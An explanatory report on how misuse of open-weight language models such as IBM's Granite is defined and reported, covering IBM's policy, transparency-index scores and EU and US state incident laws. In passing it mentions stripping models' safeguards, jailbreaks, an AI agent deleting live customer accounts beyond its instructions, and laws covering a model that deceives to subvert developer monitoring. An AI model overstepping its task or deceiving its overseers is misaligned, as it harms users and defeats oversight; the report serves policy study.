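# Defining and Reporting Critical Misuse of Open-Weight Language Models

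## What a developer can and cannot see after releasing model weights

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text in response. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts to hold what the model learns from its data. A company that trains a model can keep the weights on its own machines and let people use the model only through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests and get answers back. This is called a closed model. The company can also post the weights on the internet for anyone to download, run and modify, which makes it an open-weight model. IBM does this with Granite, a family of language models for business use, and released the fourth generation under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and pass on the files.

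IBM's policy for Granite defines a critical misuse incident as model use that leads to material real-world harm, and gives malicious misinformation and foreign-backed offensive cyber operations as examples. To apply that definition, IBM first has to learn that the misuse took place, and publishing the weights removes most of the usual ways to find out.

"Open-weight" is a more accurate name for these models than the common term "open source", because most developers who publish weights hold back the training code and data (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The difference matters little for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run a model and to change it.

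### What changes on release

Every request to a closed model passes through servers that the developer controls or uses under contract, so the developer can log and filter requests, suspend an account or withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. Four months later, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the two cases and notes that people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month and that OpenAI had no way to take those copies back.

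*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties that set open weights apart: broader access, more room for customisation, the ability to run the model locally, no means of rescinding access and no means of monitoring or moderating use. These properties are hard to separate. A hospital may choose an open-weight model so that patient files never leave the building, but the developer then has no logs to read and no account to suspend. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the developer's safeguards. If the developer later finds a fault and publishes a corrected version, users do not have to install it.

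Open-weight models are also not far behind the best closed ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at several months, and Bengio and colleagues put it at under a year on prominent benchmarks. Licence terms do little to make up for the loss of control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence forbade it. Granite's licence, Apache 2.0, lists no forbidden uses.

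The developer can see a download count, but it is only a rough measure of use. Lambert and Brand (2026) explain in *The ATOM Report* that Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, counts any request for a model file as a download. A firm that downloads the weights once and serves thousands of people from its own machines may add one to the total, while an automated testing system that downloads the same file every night adds hundreds. Lambert and Brand find that the counts still agree well with other measures of use, so a developer can use them to compare the popularity of models, but not to learn who is using a model or for what.

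### One model, from developer to end user

IBM directs people who want the eight-billion-parameter version of Granite 4.2, for example, to Hugging Face, its own service watsonx.ai, companies such as Replicate that run models for paying customers, and Ollama and LM Studio, two programs for running models on one's own computer. At release, IBM knows how it trained the model and how the model performed in tests. IBM signed the Granite 4.0 files cryptographically so that recipients can check that a file is IBM's original, but IBM can't use the signature to learn who has a copy.

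Hugging Face can see uploads and downloads, but not the prompts that people type into a downloaded copy, because the copy runs elsewhere. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) drew on the site's internal logs, which made it possible to count one download per user per day, a precision that the public counts lack. Staff at the site can also take a model's page down. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, though a motivated one can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Staff must first find the offending model among more than two million, which is difficult, and Casper and colleagues note that such platforms struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules. The obvious first step for a researcher or journalist who finds a harmful model publicly listed is to complain to the site, so Hugging Face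 may hear of the problem well before IBM does.

A company that offers Granite as a service runs the weights on its own servers and sells access. It can oversee use much as the provider of a closed model can, by logging prompts, filtering them and closing accounts. An investigator who traces an attack back to the service will probably write to the company. IBM receives none of this information unless the company passes it on. A host may also choose not to monitor use. IBM says it does not monitor or log customers' use of foundation models on watsonx.ai, where it is the host. A customer who loses an account can also download the same weights and keep using them.

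A fine-tuner trains the released model further on new data, producing a derivative model. Bengio and colleagues mention legal drafting, medical notes and minority languages as ordinary reasons for doing so. The fine-tuner knows what went into the new training, but sees other people's prompts only if she also runs the derivative for them. If she keeps the derivative to herself, IBM has practically no way of knowing that it exists. *Public Safety*, part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), noted this difficulty in 2024. If she publishes the derivative, she loses control of it just as IBM lost control of the original, and others may build on her version.

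Many downloads go through such intermediaries. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues found that, among models created in the year to August 2025, the lmstudio-community account had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4 per cent. That account republishes other developers' models in forms that run on ordinary computers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trains its own models, came second with 9.6 per cent. Many people who run a model therefore got it from someone other than its developer, sometimes through a chain of two or three intermediaries. Lambert and Brand trace these chains through a Hugging Face label that records which model another was derived from. The site's data often lacked such details, so Longpre, Akiki and colleagues had to hire annotators, and no developer has a complete record of the models derived from its own.

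Only one capable person or team has to remove a model's safeguards for others to use the modified version. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes how a professional team can produce such a version and repost it for people with no special skill to download. The clearest case so far is image generation, where, according to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

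Only the person running a copy of the model on a private machine sees the prompts and answers, and no company further up the chain can stop the model from running. Any harm is discovered by others, such as a fraud victim, a newspaper that finds invented articles under its name, or a security firm called in after a break-in. They may not know which model was involved. The user knows but has good reason to keep quiet. IBM initially knows neither that the harm occurred nor that its model was involved.

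Tse and colleagues suggest some indirect ways to learn about misuse. A developer can study abuse on comparable closed services and infer that similar things are happening with downloaded copies, monitor derivatives that people post publicly, and join arrangements through which organisations warn one another of incidents. They concede that these methods still leave a gap in what the developer can see. The methods can reveal kinds of misuse, which helps a developer who is planning the next release, but a policy that depends on particular incidents requires facts about those incidents, which have to come from outside the developer.

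Closed developers that sell access through an API also often know little about what their customers build with it, and they publish little of what they do know. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest round of a recurring assessment of what AI developers disclose, found that they disclose the least about training data, computing power, and the use and impact of their models after release.

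### Flaws, hazards, incidents and misuse

Suppose that a report does reach the developer. It may concern any of several different things, for which people use overlapping words.

A **flaw** is the broadest of them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting system, defines it as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. IBM pays outsiders who find flaws in its Granite models through a bug bounty run by HackerOne, which invites selected researchers to attack the models while protective filters such as IBM's Granite Guardian are active. A way to get a forbidden answer past the filter is a flaw even if it has not hurt anyone.

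A **hazard** is a circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. For example, a publicly posted Granite derivative tuned to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up their passwords, is a hazard until somebody uses it on a victim. Security professionals often say "vulnerability" where safety engineers say "hazard", and Longpre, Zhu and colleagues give both words the same core definition, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident.

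In a **security incident**, somebody attacks the systems of a developer or a service. Bengio and colleagues mention intruders who got into Microsoft's email systems. Such an attack need not involve using a language model. Weight theft, which closed developers fear most, matters little for Granite because IBM gives the weights away. An intruder could still take over an account IBM uses to publish the weights and replace them with a doctored file.

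In a **misuse incident**, people use a model to cause harm. The model may be working as its developer built it, with no fault to repair. In a possible example from NTIA, Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta, "may have helped" attackers download employees' login credentials. The wording is cautious, as one would expect when the developer has no logs to show whether the model was used.

**Harm from a model acting outside its instructions** has no human wrongdoer. Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a model that can carry out commands on a computer, to delete some old test records, and the agent also deletes live customer accounts. The damage may be as great as in a deliberate attack, but nobody intended it, so an inquiry would examine the model, the instructions and the permissions the company had granted. Bengio and colleagues likewise distinguish malicious use, which they define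 by the intention to cause harm, from malfunction, which they define as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended.

One case can fall into several of these categories. A researcher reports a way around the filters (a flaw). Someone else publishes a derivative model that exploits it (a hazard), and a criminal group uses that model to defraud pensioners (a misuse incident). If the group also breaks into a bank, that is a security incident for the bank but not for IBM. A developer who keeps the first label the case was given may send it to engineers to fix the software, without ever asking whether anyone was harmed.

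*FLARE-AI* defines "incidents" as real-world events that resulted in harm, loss or policy violations. A user who breaks a rule without harming anyone has caused an incident under this definition, but the violation would not meet IBM's test of material real-world harm.

### Why a developer would single out critical misuse

The channels that receive such reports vary widely. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that some accepted only vulnerabilities, while others took hazards and incidents of every kind. The systems' forms ranged from seven fields to 53. Longer forms give the recipient more information for sorting reports, but they also discourage people from reporting. The researchers propose accepting everything and classifying it early, but the recipient must still decide which reports to handle first.

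Many of the reports a developer receives will not be urgent. IBM Research says of its bug bounty that there is little use in breaking a model's safeguards in a sandbox (an isolated test setting) with attacks that Granite Guardian can already stop. Credible evidence that a foreign service is using a Granite derivative against a power company would be urgent. IBM staff would have to drop other work, establish which model the attackers used, contact hosts and possibly victims, and consider a public statement, which could alert the attackers or accuse the wrong party. No company could do this for every jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards). Because the weights are open, IBM also cannot itself cut off the user and will often have to ask other companies to act. They are more likely to listen if such requests are rare, which is another reason to be selective.

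Setting a threshold for critical misuse can lead a developer to overlook a large campaign, though, and this risk is greater when the weights are open. A closed developer who dismisses a minor complaint can check its logs a month later and find that the complaint was part of a large campaign. IBM has no such logs for downloaded copies. A handful of complaints, each too minor to count as critical, may be the only evidence of a campaign that the company ever receives, so it needs to keep them and compare them with later complaints.

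## IBM's definition of a critical misuse incident, clause by clause

IBM set its threshold in a policy of about 200 words called "Critical Misuse Incident Reporting". The company submitted it to the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), a university's assessment of corporate transparency that scores developers on 100 indicators, worth one point each. IBM pasted in the policy as its response to indicator 81, which covers whether a developer discloses misuse incidents involving its model. The response doesn't link to the policy on IBM's own website, so a security firm that wanted to know the rules might have to look for them in the FMTI.

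### The policy and its procedure

IBM defines a critical misuse incident as "model use that leads to material … real-world harm". The omitted text points to a footnote, where IBM calls materiality "an executive leadership determination" based on "the relevance and significance of the critical misuse identified". IBM follows the definition with two examples, malicious misinformation and foreign-backed offensive cybersecurity operations, and says the list is not exhaustive.

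The policy applies to open-source Granite models. IBM releases the whole Granite family under Apache 2.0, so this clause mainly excludes any other models the company offers. The clause doesn't limit where the model runs, so the policy covers a criminal who rents Granite through watsonx.ai as well as one who downloads it.

IBM does not mention derivative models. One could argue that a fine-tuned copy is still Granite, because it was made from IBM's weights, or that it belongs to whoever changed it. This matters in practice because the Granite team receives only reports flagged as concerning Granite, and a derivative's name may not include "Granite". Anyone who reports such a case and knows the parent model can help by naming it in the first line.

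Suppose a security firm finds a copy of Granite on a server that intruders used to attack a water company, and reports it on IBM's HackerOne page. IBM's Product Security Incident Response Team (PSIRT), which receives and sorts security reports, decides whether the report concerns Granite. If it does, PSIRT forwards the ticket to the watsonx team and to the Granite team's senior technical program manager for AI governance and security "focal", IBM's word for a point of contact. If IBM then classes the event as a critical misuse incident, the policy takes effect, and the Granite team tries to respond within 48 hours or as soon as possible. The focal may recommend disclosure, and IBM may publish something on the Granite website, in the Granite documentation, on its research blog or elsewhere.

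Most of these steps are not binding. The Granite team "endeavors" to respond, and disclosure "may" follow. The policy uses "must" only once, to require that incident reports go to PSIRT. Outsiders have no obligation to report to IBM, so the requirement presumably applies to people who already work with IBM. It would affect, for instance, the community triagers who read feedback about Granite on GitHub, Hugging Face and Reddit, where a complaint about misuse could easily appear first.

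The 48-hour target is also less strict than it looks. "As soon as possible" allows a slower response, and IBM does not say whether a response means an acknowledgement or some action. The 48 hours seem to start only once IBM has classed the event as critical, which depends on executives deciding that it is material. They have no deadline for that decision, so a report could wait two weeks for it and the Granite team could still meet its target. IBM also does not say who makes the final decision to publish after the focal has made a recommendation.

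### What the wording includes and leaves out

A company that sells access to a closed model can define misuse as a breach of its terms of use. Customers of IBM's watsonx.ai agree not to distribute false or misleading content and not to distribute or intentionally generate malware, which comes close to the policy's two examples. For downloaded copies of Granite, IBM publishes only a guide to recommended and discouraged uses. A propagandist who publishes even one false article generated by Granite on watsonx.ai therefore breaches his contract, but he could publish any number generated by a downloaded copy without breaching any agreement with IBM.

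A test of harm applies equally to both cases, which suits a model that people obtain through so many channels. But harm comes after the act and often takes even longer to notice, so a policy that requires harm gives IBM little chance to step in early.

The definition does not require intent. Its operative words are only "model use", although the word "misuse" and the adjectives "malicious" and "offensive" in the examples suggest a wrongdoer. Suppose a nurse asks Granite to summarise a patient's file, the summary leaves out an allergy, and the patient nearly dies after an injection. Read literally, the definition covers this as model use that led to material harm, even though the nurse did nothing wrong. It would also cover an AI agent that deletes live customer accounts by mistake.

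IBM probably did not mean to include such cases, and the policy's title gives it good grounds to send them elsewhere. Still, the broad wording helps people who report incidents, because they rarely know who was using the model, let alone what the user wanted. If the definition required intent, IBM could reject their reports for lack of proof. IBM could keep that advantage and exclude the nurse by adding that accidents in ordinary use should be reported as flaws.

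In ordinary English, a use that "leads to" harm is one that has already caused harm, so a hazard alone does not qualify. An attack that the water company's staff stop at the login page probably does not qualify either, even if a foreign government paid for it.

The examples make this a little less certain, because both name a kind of activity without specifying an amount of harm, such as a number of people deceived, computers disabled or dollars lost. IBM writes that critical misuse "may include" foreign-backed cyber operations, which suggests that some of them are not critical, though the definition could also be read as covering every such operation, whatever its results. On the narrower reading, the person who sorts reports can use the examples to see which topics deserve a second look, but not to settle a case. For instance, only the executives' judgement of materiality would distinguish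 a propaganda site with forty readers from one with forty million, since both publish malicious misinformation.

As worded, the footnote on materiality is circular. An event is critical misuse only if the harm is material, but executives are to decide whether the harm is material by looking at "the critical misuse identified". IBM presumably means *suspected* critical misuse, and adding that word would fix the problem.

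Under the footnote, executives also consider the significance of the misuse, whereas the definition depends on the harm. A new technique used to rob one pensioner may be significant to IBM's engineers, even though far more harm is done by a familiar technique that is used to rob ten thousand and from which the engineers may learn nothing.

### Conflicts with IBM's other answers

The policy depends on a reporting channel that IBM built for software vulnerabilities, and some of the company's other answers to the index are hard to reconcile with the policy. Under indicator 77, IBM describes its vulnerability disclosure programme, which uses the same HackerOne page. The programme covers a harmful or unsafe model response if the person obtained it through an IBM product and within the terms of use. It excludes adversarial attacks and "misuse of the model".

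IBM asks people to report misuse on a page that also excludes it, but the two are compatible because the exclusion seems to concern how the person making the report got the response. A researcher who tricks Granite into giving instructions for a bomb cannot submit the result as a vulnerability under this programme, but IBM can still accept reports of other people's crimes.

The programme's full text, which IBM copied into its answer on security incidents (indicator 80), is harder to reconcile with the policy. The programme accepts only "exploitable security vulnerabilities" and CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of software flaws) in IBM's products, services and websites. IBM asks for the steps that identify or recreate the vulnerability and warns that it will reject findings that do not demonstrate an actionable one. The security firm in the example has no vulnerability to demonstrate,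 because the intruders ran a model that anyone may download. An accurate report of this critical misuse would therefore fail the published conditions of the channel IBM names for such reports. PSIRT may well overlook the conditions in practice, but an outsider who reads them first has good reason not to submit a report.

IBM also tells people to leave out anything that may identify an individual, including names, contact information and IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet). This is a sensible privacy rule for a report about a software bug, but it also conflicts with reporting both of the activities that IBM chose as examples. After a break-in, the attackers' IP addresses are among the first things an investigator would want to pass on, and a report on a propaganda campaign would naturally name the accounts behind it. The firm could file a bare summary and send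 the evidence later by another route, but IBM mentions no such route in its answer.

A smaller difficulty is that IBM wants reports only on products it still supports. It sometimes retires Granite versions from watsonx.ai, with at least 90 days' notice, but downloaded copies keep working. The misuse policy has no such cut-off, so it covers fraud committed with a retired version, even though the victim's report may fall outside IBM's reporting programme.

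IBM also asks customers to report potential product issues to its Technical Support department instead of HackerOne. This does no harm as long as support staff pass any report of misuse to PSIRT, as the policy's only "must" appears to require.

IBM aims to answer new vulnerability reports within seven business days and critical misuse incidents within 48 hours. These targets are compatible because the first applies to PSIRT's initial reply to any report, and the second to the Granite team's response to an event that IBM already regards as critical. IBM puts its average time to a first response on HackerOne at 11 hours, so most people will not wait a week. But if PSIRT fails to recognise a misuse report as urgent, the report could wait the full seven business days before the Granite team hears of it. IBM could prevent this by counting the 48 hours from when the report is filed.

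In its answer to indicator 74, IBM says it has no external usage data for any distribution method of Granite. Under related indicators, it writes that its own terms bar it from seeing such data even for watsonx.ai. This is also consistent with receiving reports, since a company can receive them without usage data, although it cannot check them against its own records.

IBM also uses no mechanism for detecting text generated by Granite. It states this under indicator 91 and explains that Granite focuses on small models for lower-risk applications. That explanation fits poorly with a policy whose first example is malicious misinformation. If IBM thinks such misuse is likely enough to name, it has a reason to want a way to recognise Granite's text.

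The conflicts over scope and evidence probably arose because IBM attached the misuse policy to an existing channel without rewriting the channel's rules. IBM wrote the programme's text for its products in general and last updated it on 19 March 2025. According to that text, IBM takes part in no bug bounty, but under indicator 77 the company describes the Granite bounty it was about to launch. A sentence on the HackerOne page allowing reports of misuse, and a private way to send evidence, would resolve most of the conflicts.

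### What indicator 81 rewards

The index's team awards the point for indicator 81 if a developer states how to report misuse, how quickly it will respond, and whether and when it discloses the results. The developer does not have to make every incident public. It also does not have to define severity or set a threshold for reviewing complaints, so IBM's definition of critical misuse did not earn it the point.

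IBM's answer is weakest on disclosure. Under the criteria, a developer should say whether and when it discloses results, but IBM wrote only that disclosure may follow and where it might appear. The scorers accepted this, noting that the answer covered "how something might be disclosed".

The criteria probably also shaped IBM's policy. They cover actors who misuse a model to cause real-world harm, "such as misinformation operations or cybersecurity attacks", and come with a sample answer in which an invented company promises acknowledgement within 48 hours and a public report within seven days of a patch. IBM's policy refers to real-world harm, gives the same two examples and sets the same 48-hour deadline. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies prepared their reports in May and June 2025 using detailed instructions for each indicator, so IBM's staff would have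 had access to this wording.

The two examples are therefore poor evidence that IBM has seen such misuse of Granite or considers these kinds the most likely. The words IBM added are better evidence of its own choices. "Critical", "material", "malicious", "foreign-backed" and "offensive" all narrow the index's wording. IBM's definition is broader in one respect, because it omits the index's reference to actors who misuse the model, so the nurse's accident fits it.

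Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes each company's scored answers. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer that also releases open weights, followed the sample answer almost word for word. It gives an email address and a website for reports, commits to acknowledging them within 72 hours and says it does not publish results. It gave the same text for security incidents and earned both points.

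AI21's answer is less detailed than IBM's, with no definition and no account of who reads the reports, but in some ways it is more useful to a person with something to report. The promise covers any incident, AI21 "commits" where IBM "endeavors", and there is no doubt that the results will appear. Elsewhere in its report, AI21 invites people to use the same email address for "suspected misuse", so a victim would not have to present the case as a software vulnerability.

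Writer, an American company that sells a closed model to businesses, earned the point by giving users of its platform a button to flag outputs as inaccurate or inappropriate. A team reviews flagged outputs within 30 days. According to Stanford CRFM, this met all three requirements. Customers can also contact Writer's support staff. The button works better for reporting bad answers than misuse, because the person who sees the output is the one who asked for it. A fraudster will not flag his own phishing email, and his victim cannot use the button.

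The company Writer currently publishes no incident reports and said so. It did not clearly say whether it publishes reports of security incidents, so the scorers withheld that point. Under these criteria, a developer can earn a point by stating that it does not publish reports, but not by leaving the question unanswered.

Meta, which develops the open-weight Llama models, disclosed nothing about security incidents or misuse incidents, and Stanford CRFM gave it zero on both in its index. Meta did earn points for its bug bounty and its policy on disclosing vulnerabilities. Researchers who find a flaw in Llama can therefore report it to Meta, but Meta did not disclose any way for people harmed by a Llama user to report the harm.

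| Developer | Where to report misuse | Stated response time | Publication of results | Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | HackerOne, then PSIRT | 48 hours or as soon as possible, for critical incidents | May follow | 1 |
| AI21 Labs | Email or website | Acknowledgement within 72 hours | None | 1 |
| Writer | Button in the product, or support staff | Review within 30 days | None at present | 1 |
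| Meta | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |

A company that scores zero may still act against misuse. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records no answer from OpenAI on indicator 81 and gives it a zero, although OpenAI earned the point for security incidents. Two months after the index appeared, OpenAI published a report on the misuse of ChatGPT. According to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026), the company had closed the accounts of romance scammers, users with ties to Chinese law enforcement, and influence campaigns, including one that aimed to smear Japan's prime minister.

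Publishing such a report would not by itself have satisfied indicator 81, which requires a stated procedure for receiving and handling reports. A developer can earn the point before anyone has reported an incident, and IBM does not indicate in its answer whether anyone has used its procedure yet.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* covers 13 companies, and between three and six of them earned the point for indicator 81. IBM, AI21 and Writer earned it, but Meta and OpenAI did not. The indicator is one of seven on monitoring after release, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored zero on all seven.

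It can be inferred from Anthropic's other scores that it earned no points for misuse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that Anthropic earned every point that OpenAI earned except those for the bug bounty and data deletion. OpenAI earned five of the seven monitoring points, one of them for its bug bounty, so Anthropic must have earned the other four. Those four make up Anthropic's entire total for the group. Amazon scored four in the group and Google and Mistral three each, but those totals do not show whether any of them earned the point for indicator 81.

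IBM is unusual among its peers in having a policy at all. Of the five companies the index assessed on open-weight models, only IBM and AI21 earned the point. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta did not, and the index's paper calls these three arguably the most prominent open developers of 2025.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's public page, lists the December 2025 edition as current and mentions no 2026 revision. IBM's answers predate that edition, since they refer to Granite 4.0 as an upcoming release. IBM may have changed the rules on the HackerOne page since March 2025, so it is worth reading the current version before filing a report.

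## How AI laws define a reportable incident, and which developers they bind

IBM wrote its definition of critical misuse voluntarily, but since 2024 the European Union and three American states have passed laws that require some AI developers to report incidents to public authorities. A developer should find out whether any of these laws binds it before writing its own policy, because a legal deadline applies even if executives have not yet decided whether a harm was material.

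None of the laws requires the developer of a small open-weight model, such as the eight-billion-parameter Granite, to report misuse of that model. They apply to companies that train very large models or supply AI systems for sensitive purposes. The American definitions also leave out most misinformation and most cyber operations, regardless of the model's size.

### The European Union

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an event involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four harms: a person's death or serious harm to a person's health; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; the infringement of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025).

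A single death is enough to make an incident reportable. The word "indirectly" extends the definition to harm several steps removed from the model. If a model writes a phishing email, an employee gives up her password, and an intruder uses it a week later to wreck a pumping station, the model's indirect role still counts. The word "irreversible" narrows the definition. If a water company restores the supply the next morning, the disruption was serious but perhaps not irreversible.

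Two separate duties rely on this definition. *Article 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules. If a company builds a screening tool on IBM's Granite and sells it under its own name, that company has to report, and IBM does not. The EU has postponed this duty. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, it will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Copies of Article 73 that still show August 2026 are out of date.

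The other duty, in Article 55(1)(c), matters more to a company that publishes weights. It requires companies whose general-purpose models pose what the Act calls "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 (European Commission, 2025) expressly excludes this duty, so a model developer cannot rely on that guidance to interpret it. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and according to EUbusiness the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

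A general-purpose model is presumed to have systemic risk under Article 51 if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Releasing a model under an open licence such as Apache 2.0 makes no difference to incident reporting under the Act. Article 53(2) exempts providers of free and open-source models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities and from supplying information to companies that build on the model. This exemption does not extend to models with systemic risk, and providers of other models have no incident duty. Foo (2025), in *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, reported for Reuters that other general-purpose models face requirements about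 documentation, copyright and training data.

The Act tells providers of systemic-risk models to report "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in the detail. Companies sign it voluntarily, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) points out that a provider may show compliance with the Act by other means. Under Commitment 9, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in full, signatories promise an initial report within:

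- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations.

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company must report even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model led to the harm.

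The Act's four harms do not include cybersecurity breaches, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. A signatory could therefore argue that a break-in that harmed nobody is not a serious incident. But the Code names cyberattacks and the theft of model weights as examples of breaches with a five-day reporting deadline, so a cautious signatory would report them.

Commitment 9 suits open-weight models better than one might expect. Signatories agree to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, where misuse of a downloaded copy is likely to surface. They also agree to tell users and "downstream modifiers", such as fine-tuners, how to report an incident to them or to the AI Office. Signatories must include in the full report, to the best of their knowledge, an analysis of the inputs and outputs that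 led to the harm. Developers will rarely have these inputs and outputs when the model was downloaded, and the Code lets them record what is missing in the report.

After the initial report, a signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An incident counts as resolved once the signatory has taken steps to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. A developer that cannot recall its weights may find it hard to decide when it has done enough to call an incident resolved.

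In November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The law firm act legal writes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the Commission does not regard a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

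### California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois use almost identical definitions. California acted first, with *California SB 53* (2025). The governor signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

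Each law applies to "frontier models", general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Their developers must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of these events:

- someone accesses, modifies or steals the weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of the model causes death or bodily injury;
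- the model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test that aims to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Most deliberate misuse could qualify only as a catastrophic risk, which is defined narrowly. The model must materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

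The condition about human oversight excludes most current cyber operations. If the intruders at the water company chose the target and directed the model at each stage, the attack would fall outside the definition even if it caused $2 billion of damage. The list also omits misinformation, so a campaign of false posts that set off a riot in which 60 people died would ordinarily create no duty to report.

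The clause on unauthorised access to weights rarely matters once the weights are public, though it could apply if an intruder tampered with the official files and somebody was hurt as a result.

"Loss of control" is harder to interpret because the laws do not define it. The more natural reading is that it covers a model that acts beyond the control of whoever is running it. The definition of catastrophic risk supports this reading because it refers to the control of the "developer or user". A literal reading could make any injury involving a downloaded copy reportable, since the developer has no control over those copies.

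The three states' deadlines differ more than their definitions. In California, a developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to inform the state's Office of Emergency Services. In New York, it has 72 hours to report to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it cannot gain time by postponing the decision, whereas IBM's executives could under IBM's own policy. Illinois also allows 72 hours from reasonable belief, and developers there must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

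The start date for incident reporting in Illinois is less clear. The law's section on incidents has no date of its own, but large developers must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027 and publish a safety framework from 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reporting in a sentence that begins with the 2028 date, but a developer would be safer preparing for 2027.

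| Regime | Reportable event and harm threshold | Causal wording | Who must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (from December 2027) | Serious incident: a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | "directly or indirectly leads to" | Providers of high-risk AI systems | At most 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authorities |
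| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident, as above | As above | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | "directly or indirectly" led to, or reasonable suspicion of this | Signatories with systemic-risk models | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities |
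| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, through listed conduct; any bodily injury from tampering with weights or loss of control; dangerous deception of the developer | "materially contribute", "results in", "causing" | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases |
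| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases |

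Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the same state offices. The offices must review developers' reports but need not review the public's. All three states exempt developers' reports from their public-records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. A developer can therefore comply with these laws without telling the public anything about a particular incident.

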